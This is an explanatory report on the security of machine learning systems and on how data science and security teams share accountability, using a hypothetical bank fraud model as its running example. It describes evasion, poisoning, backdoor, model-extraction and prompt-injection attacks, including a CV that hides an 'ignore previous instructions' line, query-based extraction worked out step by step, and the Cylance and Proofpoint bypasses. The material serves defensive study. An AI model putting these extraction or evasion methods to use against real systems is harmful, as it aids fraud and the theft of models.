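# Security assessment of machine learning systems and accountability between data science and security teams

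## What is a machine learning system, and who in an organisation looks after its security?

In machine learning, an algorithm works out from examples how a program should behave, instead of a programmer writing the rules by hand. This process, called training, sets the adjustable numbers, or weights, in a mathematical function called a model. A model does little without the rest of the machine learning system, and an attacker can target any part of that system: the data, the code, the interfaces through which other software queries the model, the credentials (passwords and keys) the system holds, and the people who run it.

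In most organisations, two teams are involved with such a system. The data science team, which includes machine learning engineers, collects the data and builds, tunes and maintains the models. The security team, led by the chief information security officer (CISO), protects the organisation's systems and data from attack and responds to incidents.

### A bank's fraud model

At a hypothetical bank, data scientists have built a model to detect card fraud. The bank's payment software sends the details of each payment to the model through an interface and gets back a score, and the bank blocks any payment that scores too high. Criminals attempt $10 million of fraud on the bank's cards each year. The bank blocks 90% of it by value, so $1 million gets through. If it blocked only 80%, its loss would double to $2 million.

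*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes real-world card-fraud detection as a mixture of hand-written rules and machine learning. Some inputs come straight from the payment, such as the amount or the merchant's country. The system computes others from the past transactions of the card or payment terminal. Investigators look only at the few payments the system marks as most suspicious.

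The same work sets out a threat model, meaning a statement of who might attack, what access they have, how they would attack and what they would gain. The fraudster chooses the amount and may know some fixed details of a stolen card, but usually does not know its transaction history. The supply of cards is limited and the bank can block each one, so the fraudster risks losing a card with each failed attempt.

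### From raw data to daily use

*A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (Eken, Pallewatta and colleagues, 2024) covers 198 academic and industry sources on MLOps, the practice of putting models into use and keeping them working. The table applies the paper's account of stages and roles to the bank.

| Stage | What happens at the bank | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
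| Planning | Staff define the problem, the rules that apply and the security objectives | Business analysts, domain experts, data scientists and engineers, security experts |
| Data collection and preparation | Staff gather past payments, correct errors and label each payment as fraud or genuine | Data engineers, with data scientists and fraud specialists |
| Training | An algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels well | Data scientists |
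| Testing | Data scientists try the model on payments it has not seen and compare it with a baseline | Data scientists, with machine learning engineers and business staff |
| Deployment | Engineers package the model and connect it to the payment software | Machine learning, MLOps and software engineers |
| Monitoring | Engineers watch the data, the scores and the computing load, and call for retraining when fraud patterns shift | Mainly MLOps engineers |

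The sequence is a loop, since monitoring leads back to new data and another round of training. Security experts have most to do near the start. Eken and colleagues found that they set security requirements at the outset, address possible attacks as data comes in and colleagues construct the model's inputs, and enforce secure coding. The sources disagree on who these experts are. Some describe a dedicated security team, while others describe data and software engineers who know about security. In most of these accounts, monitoring is about whether the model still performs well, and security is one item among several.

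ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, adds secure disposal of the model and its data as a last stage. The standard assigns duties to "developers", who create or adapt a model, "system operators", who deploy and maintain it, and "data custodians", who control the data's permissions and integrity. The bank is both developer and operator because it builds and deploys its own model, and it still has to work out which department carries out each duty.

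### Attacks, and why a patch seldom ends them

In ordinary software, a vulnerability is often a mistake that somebody can locate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses SQL injection as the familiar example. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the input as a command.

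Machine learning systems also have bugs of this kind in their servers and interfaces, and the usual fixes work on them. The attacks described below instead exploit what a model has learned or how it learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of such attacks, groups them by whether they occur during training or after deployment.

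In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a deployed model so that the model gives the wrong output the attacker wants. For example, a thief whose $900 electronics purchase fails, but who then gets three $290 supermarket purchases through, has evaded the bank's model. If *f* is the model, *x* the original input and *o* the desired output, the attacker looks for a change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *o*. Research on images usually requires *δ* to be too small for a person to notice. The card thief's changes don't have to be that small, because hardly any payments reach a human investigator.

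The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* explains that a model learns only an approximation of the true boundary between, say, fraud and honest spending, and that evasion is a search for places where the two differ. There is therefore no faulty line of code to correct. The bank can add the successful frauds to its training data with the right label. This moves the boundary but leaves other gaps, and it often makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary payments. People also attempt evasion outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 ID.me, a face recognition service used by US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

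Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Suppose the bank labels a payment as genuine when no customer disputes it. A criminal group could open accounts, make hundreds of odd-looking payments to itself and dispute none of them. The next round of training would then teach the model that such payments are normal. Spammers tried something similar on Gmail's filter around 2016 by sending it millions of emails. A backdoor attack is a more selective form of poisoning, in which the model works properly unless an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose.

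The remedy for poisoning is to find the bad records, delete them and retrain the model. ETSI expects that bad records will be found after training, "if at all", so it tells developers to document where public training data came from.

In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's function by querying it. Someone with access to the bank's scoring interface might send it thousands of made-up payments and train a second model on the scores it returns. This imperfect copy may behave much like the original, and the attacker can test frauds on it without the bank blocking a card. Google accused Microsoft of something close to this in 2011. It had planted fake results for nonsense search terms such as "hiybbprqag", and a few weeks later Microsoft's search engine returned the same results.

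During extraction, the interface works as designed and answers queries. The bank can make copying harder by limiting the number of queries or returning less precise scores, though Vassilev and colleagues caution that a determined attacker with enough resources can get round such limits.

Other attackers want the training data itself. They may try to establish whether a particular person's record was in it, which researchers call membership inference, or to reconstruct the records. Either attack could expose a bank customer whose payments the bank had used as examples of fraud. Academics have recovered sensitive details, including schizophrenia diagnoses, from a model trained on hospital discharge records. Such leaks are partly a by-product of learning well. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a model must memorise some training labels to come close to the best possible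 accuracy on new cases. Differential privacy is unusual among defences in having a mathematical guarantee. It adds calibrated noise during training, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record but tends to make the model less accurate.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The bank's fraud model is not a language model, but the bank would face the same problem if it used one to summarise customers' dispute letters for its investigators.

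The resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection misleads people who know web security. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data to enforce. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The damage depends on what the model can do. An AI agent is a model connected to tools and credentials that takes several steps towards a goal, so in the worst case, prompt injection gives the attacker control of those tools.

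Finally, few teams build everything themselves. They download software libraries and ready-made models, and an attacker who has altered one of these can compromise the system without touching the organisation's own network. A tampered library is the closest thing here to an ordinary vulnerability, because the team can replace it with a clean version. A backdoor in a downloaded model's weights is harder to deal with. A scanner for malicious code will not detect it, and Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived further training by later users.

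The same catalogue notes that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind cryptographers can offer, so organisations adopt most defences because they appear to work. ETSI therefore asks developers for security patches only "where possible", and for contingency plans when no update is available. Security teams that usually close a vulnerability once it is patched have to get used to risks that remain open.

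### Who does the work and who answers for it

If some risk always remains, somebody has to decide whether the organisation can accept it. The chief information security officer (CISO) informs that decision but does not always make it. A CISO sets security policy, decides how to use limited money and staff, leads the response when an attack succeeds, and tells the chief executive and the board what dangers remain. The CISO does not normally build the organisation's products or run its business lines, and may have no power to shut one down.

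The responsible person does the work, while the accountable person answers for the outcome and has authority to decide. At the bank, data scientists are responsible for retraining the fraud model, and security staff are responsible for checking the interface for weak passwords. The accountable person is whoever can take the model out of service or pay for a better one, and who has to answer to the board if the yearly loss rises from $1 million to $2 million. It is better to have only one accountable person, even when many share the work, since two accountable managers can each assume that the other is handling the problem.

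An accountable person who knowingly leaves a risk in place should do so through a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by someone with authority to run a system despite a known remaining risk. If a data scientist notices that the model misses small supermarket payments but says nothing because the overall figures look good, they have not accepted the risk on the bank's behalf, and the bank is running the risk without knowing about it.

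### Three meanings of "black box"

Discussions of who should worry about a model often run aground on the phrase "black box", which people use for quite separate conditions.

The everyday meaning is that nobody can explain the model. The bank's data scientists can print out every weight and still be unable to explain, in terms a person could follow, why the model blocked one customer's hotel booking. This is called opacity, and it affects the people who built the model as much as anyone else.

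When security researchers call a system a black box, they usually mean that the attacker doesn't know its design, though its builders may understand it well. Vassilev and colleagues define a black-box attack as one by someone who knows little or nothing about how the system works. The attacker may still have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but not the internals. Lunghi and colleagues assume that card fraudsters know the general principles of a detection system but not its weights, which change over time. An organisation that relies mainly on attackers' ignorance for protection is practising security by obscurity.

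Even specialists use "black box" in two senses. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) uses it for a setting in which the adversary has no direct access to the model. Shortly afterwards, in a passage about the need for explanations that people will accept, the paper describes models as "commonly depicted as being black-boxes".

A model can also be a black box to the organisation's own security team. If the fraud model runs on a server that sends the team no logs, the team cannot tell who queried the model, how many times, or which version responded. The bank could fix this with ordinary record-keeping and access, even if no one can explain the model's scores. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, and recommends that they search the logs for anomalies. For language models, David C suggests recording possibly the full input and output,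 and watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker usually needs some practice before an attack works.

Any of these conditions can occur without the others. A language model's weights may be free for anyone to download, yet its outputs remain largely unexplained. Twenty hand-written fraud rules in a locked folder are secret, but a new employee could understand them in an afternoon. If those rules run on a server that the security team cannot inspect, an attack on them would be as hard for the team to detect as an attack on the most complicated neural network.

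## Why is a model that nobody can explain sometimes treated as already protected?

If the bank's chief executive asked why nobody had tested the fraud model against attack, staff could give several answers that sound alike but rest on different assumptions. A data scientist might say that a criminal can't understand a model that its own builders can't explain. A manager might say that the design is secret, or that the model sits behind the firewall, which filters traffic between the bank's network and the outside world. If the bank bought part of the system, people may assume that the supplier has secured it. The engineers who review the bank's software may have skipped the model because they couldn't read it like code, so no report listed it as a problem.

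The bank could be right about one of these and wrong about the rest. Researchers have found all of them in surveys and interviews, some much more clearly than others. The samples are mostly small, and most of the work dates from before 2025.

### "If we can't understand it, an attacker can't either"

There is little evidence that people hold exactly this belief, that a model is protected because nobody can explain it, and no reliable figure for how common it is. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners to explain in their own words why particular attacks did or didn't matter to them. The closest example is a respondent who dismissed model theft because using the model took domain knowledge, so an outsider was unlikely to make "a correct interpretation" of what it did.

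Even this is a slightly different claim, since the respondent seems to have thought the organisation's own staff did understand the model. The claim is also wrong about theft, because a thief can use a copy of the model without interpreting it.

Dan Meacham, who runs information security at Legendary Entertainment, treats opacity as a problem for defenders. "What we don't see is what's inside the model," Meacham said on a podcast quoted in Black Hat MEA's *The AI black box problem*. Perhaps few security leaders believe that opacity protects them, or perhaps the belief is an assumption that people rarely mention in interviews. The available studies can't show which is true.

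### Secret designs and closed networks

Practitioners who trust secrecy to protect a model are easier to find. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at small European companies for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. One, who worked in healthcare, said that for an evasion attack somebody would have to "exactly know how we deploy", where, and with which keys. Another, at a cybersecurity company, couldn't yet imagine evasion happening in real life, apparently because the company kept its development closed.

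Others were less comfortable relying on secrecy. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). One of these organisations was a large retailer that worried that someone might reverse engineer its proprietary algorithm.

People who answer that a firewall protects the model often assume that an attacker would have to break in. When Bieringer and colleagues asked about membership inference, one participant said it could happen "only if you break in" and log in to the company's computer. Another said that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although the poisoned data would arrive in users' uploads. In both cases, the attacker could use the same access as an ordinary user.

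Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, found the same mistake in two of their 21 interviews with data scientists and engineers. P15, an engineer at a contracting firm, was concerned about evasion but thought "it can only happen on the backend of our company", where an intruder could alter the data. Yet the firm offered its models to clients through an exposed interface, where an attacker could send altered inputs and watch the results.

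P08, a data scientist and manager in banking, worried most about data breaches and regarded the security team as the first line of defence. The organisation had trained its models on sensitive financial data, and clients could query them and receive outputs. Mink and colleagues point out that an untrustworthy client could use those permitted queries to extract the training data. Even if the security team kept every intruder off the network, it might not prevent this.

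For some organisations the firewall answer is largely correct. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners about what outsiders could access. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. Almost a third (32.8%) let outsiders send queries and see the results, and another quarter left at least one question unanswered.

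The survey counted clients as insiders, so a company that sells predictions to business customers could report no outside access while many people query its model every day. Attackers may also reach a model through its training data or through the existing model it was built on. Among the respondents who kept their final training data closed to outsiders, 47% used no data from public sources, but at least 42% used some, and one in ten took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. Nearly half of all respondents started with someone else's model and trained it further.

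Some people still believe that ordinary security is enough. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, and three thought existing measures were sufficient for at least part of their AI. One of the three cited five layers of protection around the company's internal models and said the models were among the easiest systems to secure. That may be a fair judgement if outsiders can't reach those models or influence their data. Two of the three had non-technical jobs, and the third was a cybersecurity analyst.

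### Trusting the supplier

Of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues studied, 16 used toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, ten bought machine learning as a service, and two built their systems from scratch. Many of the security analysts expected the algorithms in widely used toolkits to be inherently secure against manipulation and already tested against such attacks. A customer of an online service likewise said it expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms".

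Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts were carrying over a habit from traditional software, where they could assume that a library from Google or Facebook had been through heavy security testing. The habit is sensible, and tests of a toolkit can show that its code runs safely and calculates correctly. But those tests don't cover the model that the bank trains with that code on its own payments, which the toolkit's makers have never seen. Correct calculations can still produce a model that lets three $290 supermarket purchases through.

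In McCormack and colleagues' later interviews, trust in suppliers sounded more like resignation. Ten of the 15 participants raised the problem of relying on "blind faith" in a third party's compliance. One explained that even after visiting a supplier's data centre, the company would still be trusting that it was secure, so it couldn't honestly assure its own clients either. Certificates didn't remove the doubt. Some participants described auditors who discussed their findings with the company paying them before issuing the official report. The two studies' samples are too different to show that attitudes have changed, but they do show that people may depend on a supplier's security without believing in it.

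### Left out of the review

Engineers often begin a security review of ordinary software with static analysis. A program maps the possible paths through the source code, then searches the map for dangerous patterns, such as an opening for SQL injection. A trained model has no faulty line of code to find, so there is very little for such a program to search.

Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020 that researchers had done little to develop static analysis for attacks on models. But the same paper listed free tools that test a model by attacking it while it runs. So even then, security teams could review a model, though not in the way they review code.

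In practice, the first statement often has the same effect as the second. Only one of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had proactively checked a model for weaknesses of this kind. Some worked with security teams that ran penetration tests, in which authorized testers try to break into a system, but those tests covered the infrastructure around the model. Code reviews probably didn't look for attacks on the model either. One data scientist offered colleagues a treat if they could break a new model with any input. That is a decent start, but Mink and colleagues doubt that such informal checks would reveal more sophisticated attacks.

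At the bank, a penetration tester might examine the server, the scoring interface and the passwords, and report no serious problems. A senior manager who reads "fraud detection system: no serious findings" will reasonably conclude that the system is safe. But the tester never tried to get a fraudulent payment past the model, and unless the tester states this in the report, the manager can't tell whether the model passed a test or was never tested.

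### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long had an answer to the secrecy argument. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, should need to stay hidden.

Many people know a system's design, including its builders, its operators and anyone who has left the organisation on bad terms. Replacing a leaked design may take years, while replacing a key takes moments. A good modern cipher can be entirely public because reading its specification doesn't reduce the number of possible keys, which is 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) for a 128-bit key.

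An organisation can follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing everything. Hiding a design can help a little, because an attacker has to spend time working it out. But relying on secrecy is dangerous, because a team that trusts its secret has less reason to build other protections and may not notice when the secret gets out. Secrecy also deters outsiders who would have found and reported a flaw much more than it deters those who intend to exploit one. Security researchers have developed a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the supplier privately and allows time for a repair before publishing.

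A model fits this scheme badly because it has no obvious equivalent of the key. The weights are the natural candidate, but an attacker may need only to know how the model responds to certain inputs, and every answer reveals a little of that. The bank also can't change the weights as easily as a password, because it has to retrain the model, and the new version may have similar gaps.

Andrew Burt made a more respectable argument for secrecy in Harvard Business Review's *The AI Transparency Paradox* (2019), warning that attackers can exploit explanations of a model's outputs and that releasing more information about an AI system may make it more vulnerable. In a blog post, *Is security through obscurity back?* (2019), a model developer accepted that openness creates opportunities for abuse but argued that attacks would continue without it and would be harder to defend against.

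Specifying who receives the explanation resolves much of this disagreement. The bank can give its investigators the main reasons for each score and tell the customer only that it has declined the payment. Burt's warning is a good reason to limit what outsiders see, but not to withhold information from the bank's own security team.

### Why opacity is a worse shield than secrecy

A secret gives the defender an advantage because the defender knows something the attacker doesn't, but an opaque model gives no such advantage because the defender can't explain it either. If a bank screened payments with twenty secret, hand-written rules, an employee could find the rule that should have caught a fraud and work out which other payments would get through. With an opaque model, the bank can see that the fraudulent payment received a low score but may not know what to fix.

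The thief's task is much easier. A thief can discover by trial and error that three small supermarket purchases go through, and doesn't need to know why. The thief learns the result at the till, while the bank may not find out until the customer disputes the payments.

Opacity also makes it hard to recognise an attack in progress. *Needle In The Haystack*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contrasts machine learning with older systems, which staff could check by feeding in test data and confirming that the output was predictable and explainable. Organisations often use machine learning to find patterns they didn't expect, so when a strange output appears, they can't easily tell whether it reflects a real pattern or an attacker's interference. If the bank's model suddenly starts approving a type of payment that it used to block, the cause might be a real change in how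 people shop or interference by the criminal group with the odd-looking accounts.

Part of Meacham's complaint was that staff can search logs and audit trails to find out what happened in most company systems, but that this method fails with AI models. Better record-keeping would solve part of the problem, but even a complete log would show only that the model scored a payment as safe, not why.

Security teams face the same difficulty when they buy products. In 2017, makers of security products were promoting machine learning heavily. Looking back on that year, SecurityWeek quoted Hyrum Anderson of Endgame, a security company that used machine learning in its own product. Anderson was concerned that buyers didn't know how such products worked and so couldn't evaluate them properly.

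### The case for worrying about something else

People sometimes have good reason to leave a model alone. Secrecy and restricted access raise an attacker's costs, and an attacker who expects to spend more than they can steal will probably go elsewhere. In a 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues found academic research "too generous with the attacker" in the access it assumes. Most of the published evasion attacks they compared with practice needed 100 to 1,000 queries, or more. Over a third of the respondents allowed outsiders no queries, and about 15% allowed fewer than 100. However, a similar share set no limit.

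Security teams also have other threats to deal with. An analyst told Kumar and colleagues, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", and said that attacks on models looked futuristic. (Spearphishing means sending deceptive messages aimed at particular people.) This reasoning can be sound. Suppose the bank's CISO puts the chance of a $2 million loss from phishing next year at 30%, and the chance of an equal loss from an attack on the fraud model at 3%. The expected losses are $600,000 and $60,000. If the same budget would halve either risk, spending it on phishing would save ten times as much on average.

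The 3% figure is the weak point. People usually arrive at such a figure because they have seen few attacks. In Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, only five of the 139 respondents described an attack that exploited machine learning itself, and two of those five doubted that it was deliberate. But none of the practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study monitored their models for attacks, and a team that doesn't look for attacks will find very few. The bank would record a successful evasion in its accounts as another missed fraud.

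Doubts about motive need similar caution. Seven of the 15 people whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed questioned whether attackers had the motive or the ability, and one who worked in medicine couldn't see who would gain from fooling the company's model. That doubt may well be right for a particular medical product, but it is plainly wrong for a bank. Another participant had seen common criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit partly automated fraud, probably without knowing the technique had a name.

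Familiarity with attacks on machine learning also seems to matter. In the 2022 survey, respondents who said they knew about these attacks were more worried about them and had put more protections in place. Knowledge may cause the worry, or worried people may learn more, and the survey doesn't show which.

On a ReversingLabs podcast, the security executive Malcolm Harkins described a case in which the estimate was wrong. Cylance, a company that BlackBerry later owned, used machine learning to detect malicious software. Attacks on its model had seemed possible, but nobody was seeing them in practice. Then one incident cost BlackBerry a significant amount to deal with, damaged customers' trust and led some of them not to renew. Harkins now works for a company that sells protection for models, so he has an interest in telling the story.

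## Does being hard to explain protect a model from attack?

The thief with the supermarket purchases needed only the fraud model's outputs, and an attacker can observe a model's outputs whether or not anyone can explain them. How much an attacker can learn, and how much effort it takes, depends on the kind of model and on how much each output reveals.

### Copying a simple model

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models a bank could use to score payments. It multiplies each feature of a payment, such as the amount, by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If *x* is the list of features, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant, the probability *p* satisfies

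log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

The left-hand side is called the log-odds. An attacker who queries the model chooses *x* and receives *p* from the interface, so each query gives a linear equation in which only *w* and *b* are unknown. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so an attacker can solve for all of them with *d* + 1 independent queries, or 21 queries for a model with 20 features.

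Suppose the bank's model used only two features, the amount in hundreds of dollars and whether the payment is foreign (1) or domestic (0). A dishonest merchant with access to the scoring interface sends three made-up payments.

| Made-up payment | Score returned | Log-odds | What the merchant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0, domestic | 0.0474 | −3.0 | The constant is −3.0 |
| $100, domestic | 0.0691 | −2.6 | Each $100 adds 0.4 |
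| $0, foreign | 0.1824 | −1.5 | A foreign payment adds 1.5 |

If the bank blocks every payment that scores above 0.5, which corresponds to log-odds above zero, the merchant can calculate that domestic payments get through up to $750 and foreign ones up to $375. The merchant never sent a payment near either limit. The three queries had to be independent, because domestic payments of $100, $200 and $300 would not have shown how the model scores foreign ones.

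This attack comes from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). The researchers tried it on logistic regression models they had trained on public and synthetic data. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much training data the owner used, so a model trained on ten million payments is as easy to copy as one trained on a thousand. The researchers attacked only models in their own accounts, so the work shows that the attack was possible but not whether criminals were using it.

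A neural network is harder to copy because its equations can't be solved directly, but an attacker can adjust a copy until its outputs match the original's. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a small network that had 2,225 parameters. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs. At five queries per parameter, copying a network with billions of parameters this way would take billions of queries. Such a network's size protects it from exact copying much more than its opacity does, but many attacks don't need an exact copy.

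The bank could make its answers less informative. If it rounded scores to whole percentages, the merchant would see 0.05, 0.07 and 0.18, and would put the domestic limit at $823 instead of $750. But replacing the $100 query with a $700 one would bring the estimate back to $751. The bank could also return only "approved" or "declined", with no score. The merchant would then have to find one payment that passes and one that fails, and repeatedly halve the gap between them. Ten queries narrow a $1,000 range to about a dollar. For simple linear models, Tramèr and colleagues found that such a search took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as an attack that used scores. Another method needed only 827 queries to match the original model on over 99% of inputs.

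A thief at a till has this more limited access and may lose a card with each refusal. The search is difficult because the bank can block cards, and it would be just as difficult if the bank could explain every score.

### Measuring a slope from outside

In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on all the others, so no single weight describes what an extra $100 does. Close to any particular payment, however, the score usually changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the input. An attacker can measure this by sending the payment once, changing one feature slightly, and sending it again. If *f* is the model, *h* the size of the change and *e*ᵢ a change to feature *i* alone, the slope for that feature is approximately

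[*f*(*x* + *h e*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*)] / *h*

If a $900 payment scores 0.620 and an otherwise identical $890 payment scores 0.605, the slope is 0.0015 per dollar. Repeating this for every feature gives the gradient, the list of slopes at that point. With 20 features, this again takes 21 queries, one for the original payment and one for each feature. The attacker then changes the features slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest and measures the slopes again, because they will have changed. Features such as the type of shop don't vary smoothly, so the attacker has to try the alternatives one at a time.

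An attacker can succeed without learning what a network's internal numbers mean. Tramèr and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers reconstructed a recognisable face from a face recognition model, using only remote queries and numerical approximation. The reconstruction took about 20,600 queries, or roughly two for each of the 10,304 pixels in the image. At 70 milliseconds per query, an attacker could finish in 24 minutes.

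Thousands of queries in 24 minutes would stand out on a monitored interface, and a strict query limit would stop them. Attackers therefore have good reason to do most of their work away from the interface.

### Attacking a substitute

An attacker can train their own model, called a substitute, and look for weaknesses in it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* on an image classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that had trained it automatically on pictures of handwritten digits. The researchers never saw the classifier's design or weights, only the label it returned for each image.

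They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked the classifier to label them, and trained a substitute on the answers. They then doubled the collection by adding a slightly altered copy of each image, changed in the direction that most affected the substitute's output, and had the classifier label the new images. After six rounds they had a substitute trained on up to 6,400 images, whereas the service had used 50,000. The choice of images mattered, because substitutes trained on random noise had learned nothing useful.

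The researchers had full access to the substitute's slopes, so they could alter images to fool it. They then sent those images to MetaMind. The hosted classifier, normally right about 95% of the time, got 78.72% of them wrong. A second substitute, which started from 150 images in a standard test set, raised the error rate to 84.24%. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits.

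The first substitute recognised only 67% of ordinary digits correctly and the second 81%. Both still worked because two models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries, so a change that moves an image across one model's boundary often moves it across the other's. Papernot and colleagues measured the slopes of both models and found them correlated. In a later overview, Papernot wrote that different models often share a large part of their errors.

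*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that attacks could also carry over between models of different types, including decision trees. It reported that 800 queries were enough to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered images, respectively.

These were small models with no defences, and the attackers had chosen easy tasks. On pictures of traffic signs, between 64% and 69% of the altered images fooled the target. A 2026 study described below found much lower rates against models trained to resist attack. But transfer is common enough that an attacker who can't query the bank's model may still succeed by practising on another model trained on similar payments.

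### Two security products in 2019

Cylance, which was part of BlackBerry by 2019, used a neural network in its antivirus software to score each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (safest). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the Australian security company's researchers, who said they were not AI experts, got malicious files past the software.

The researchers turned on the detailed logs in Cylance's product, which recorded the scores, so they could see how any change to a file affected the result. They also took the software apart and found a way to run its scoring code directly, even though Cylance had obscured the code and encrypted the model. The attack therefore relied on the software's internals as well as its outputs.

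The network used about 7,000 features, and the researchers didn't try to work out what most of them did. They noticed that text inside a file could strongly affect its score, and that adding harmless text from a particular legitimate program made malicious files look safe. One well-known hacking tool's score rose from −852 to +999. In a test of 384 malicious files, 88.54% passed as safe once altered.

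BlackBerry Cylance disputed that the bypass was "universal". SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* quotes the company as saying that the technique got past one component of the product in certain circumstances. Skylight had published on 18 July without giving the company a chance to prepare a fix, and the company released one three days later. The fix added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

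The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability note, gives two success rates for the bypass, about 85% as reported and 50% in Cylance's own tests. The centre judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. It expected the fix to block the specific text that Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It inferred this from attacks on other neural networks, and acknowledged that it had no public evidence about whether the structure of files made tampering harder. In September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that it had fixed the business edition, but they couldn't check this.

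The second case involved Proofpoint, whose software filters companies' email. The software wrote scores into email headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, someone who collected enough of these scores could build a copy of the model, learn from it what produced a good score, and write emails to get one. Unlike the Cylance attack, this one relied on scores that the product itself revealed.

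Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that the issue affected all versions of its email protection product, but rated its severity as low (3.7 out of 10). The copied score was an interim one that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and the engine that produced it wasn't used to detect viruses. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. The company advised customers to reject mail for non-existent recipients, since bounce messages for such mail could carry scores back to the sender. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective.

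Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but its main point is reasonable. Outsiders could copy part of the filter, but the record doesn't establish that malicious emails reached inboxes. The Cylance case is stronger evidence of a working bypass but weaker evidence about black-box access. In both cases, the model's complexity did little to stop people from finding what they needed.

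### Defences that hide the slope

If attackers rely on slopes, a designer might try to leave them no useful slope to follow, which researchers call gradient masking. This is close to deliberately making a model opaque to protect it, and for a time it seemed to work.

Suppose the bank rounded every amount to the nearest $50 before scoring it. A change of $1 would rarely affect the score, so an attacker measuring the slope would get zero and not know whether to raise or lower the amount. But the $290 supermarket purchase would still go through. Rounding makes the gap harder to find but doesn't close it, and the attacker can still find it by changing the amount in bigger steps.

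Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each was meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on hiding or scrambling the gradient. The researchers defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's paper set for attackers.

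They used a different method for each way of hiding the slope. Where a defence contained a step like the bank's rounding, they ran the model normally but calculated the slope as if that step were a smooth function. If the defence added randomness, they averaged the slope over many runs. Other defences passed the input through so many stages of calculation that the slope became too small or too large to use, so they rewrote the problem in different variables. Four of the seven defended models had 0% accuracy under attack, and the others had 5%, 9% and 55%.

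The two defences that didn't hide their slopes both used adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. One of them still classified 47% of a standard set of small photographs correctly when the attackers knew everything about the model. That figure is modest, but it was in line with what the defence's designers had claimed.

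Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence only hides the model's slope. One is that attackers without access to the model do better than attackers with full access. Full access should never be a disadvantage, since an attacker can ignore the extra information. It can be one here because attackers without access work from a substitute model, which doesn't inherit the defence, so its slopes remain usable. Papernot and colleagues had already found that their substitutes got round earlier defences for this reason.

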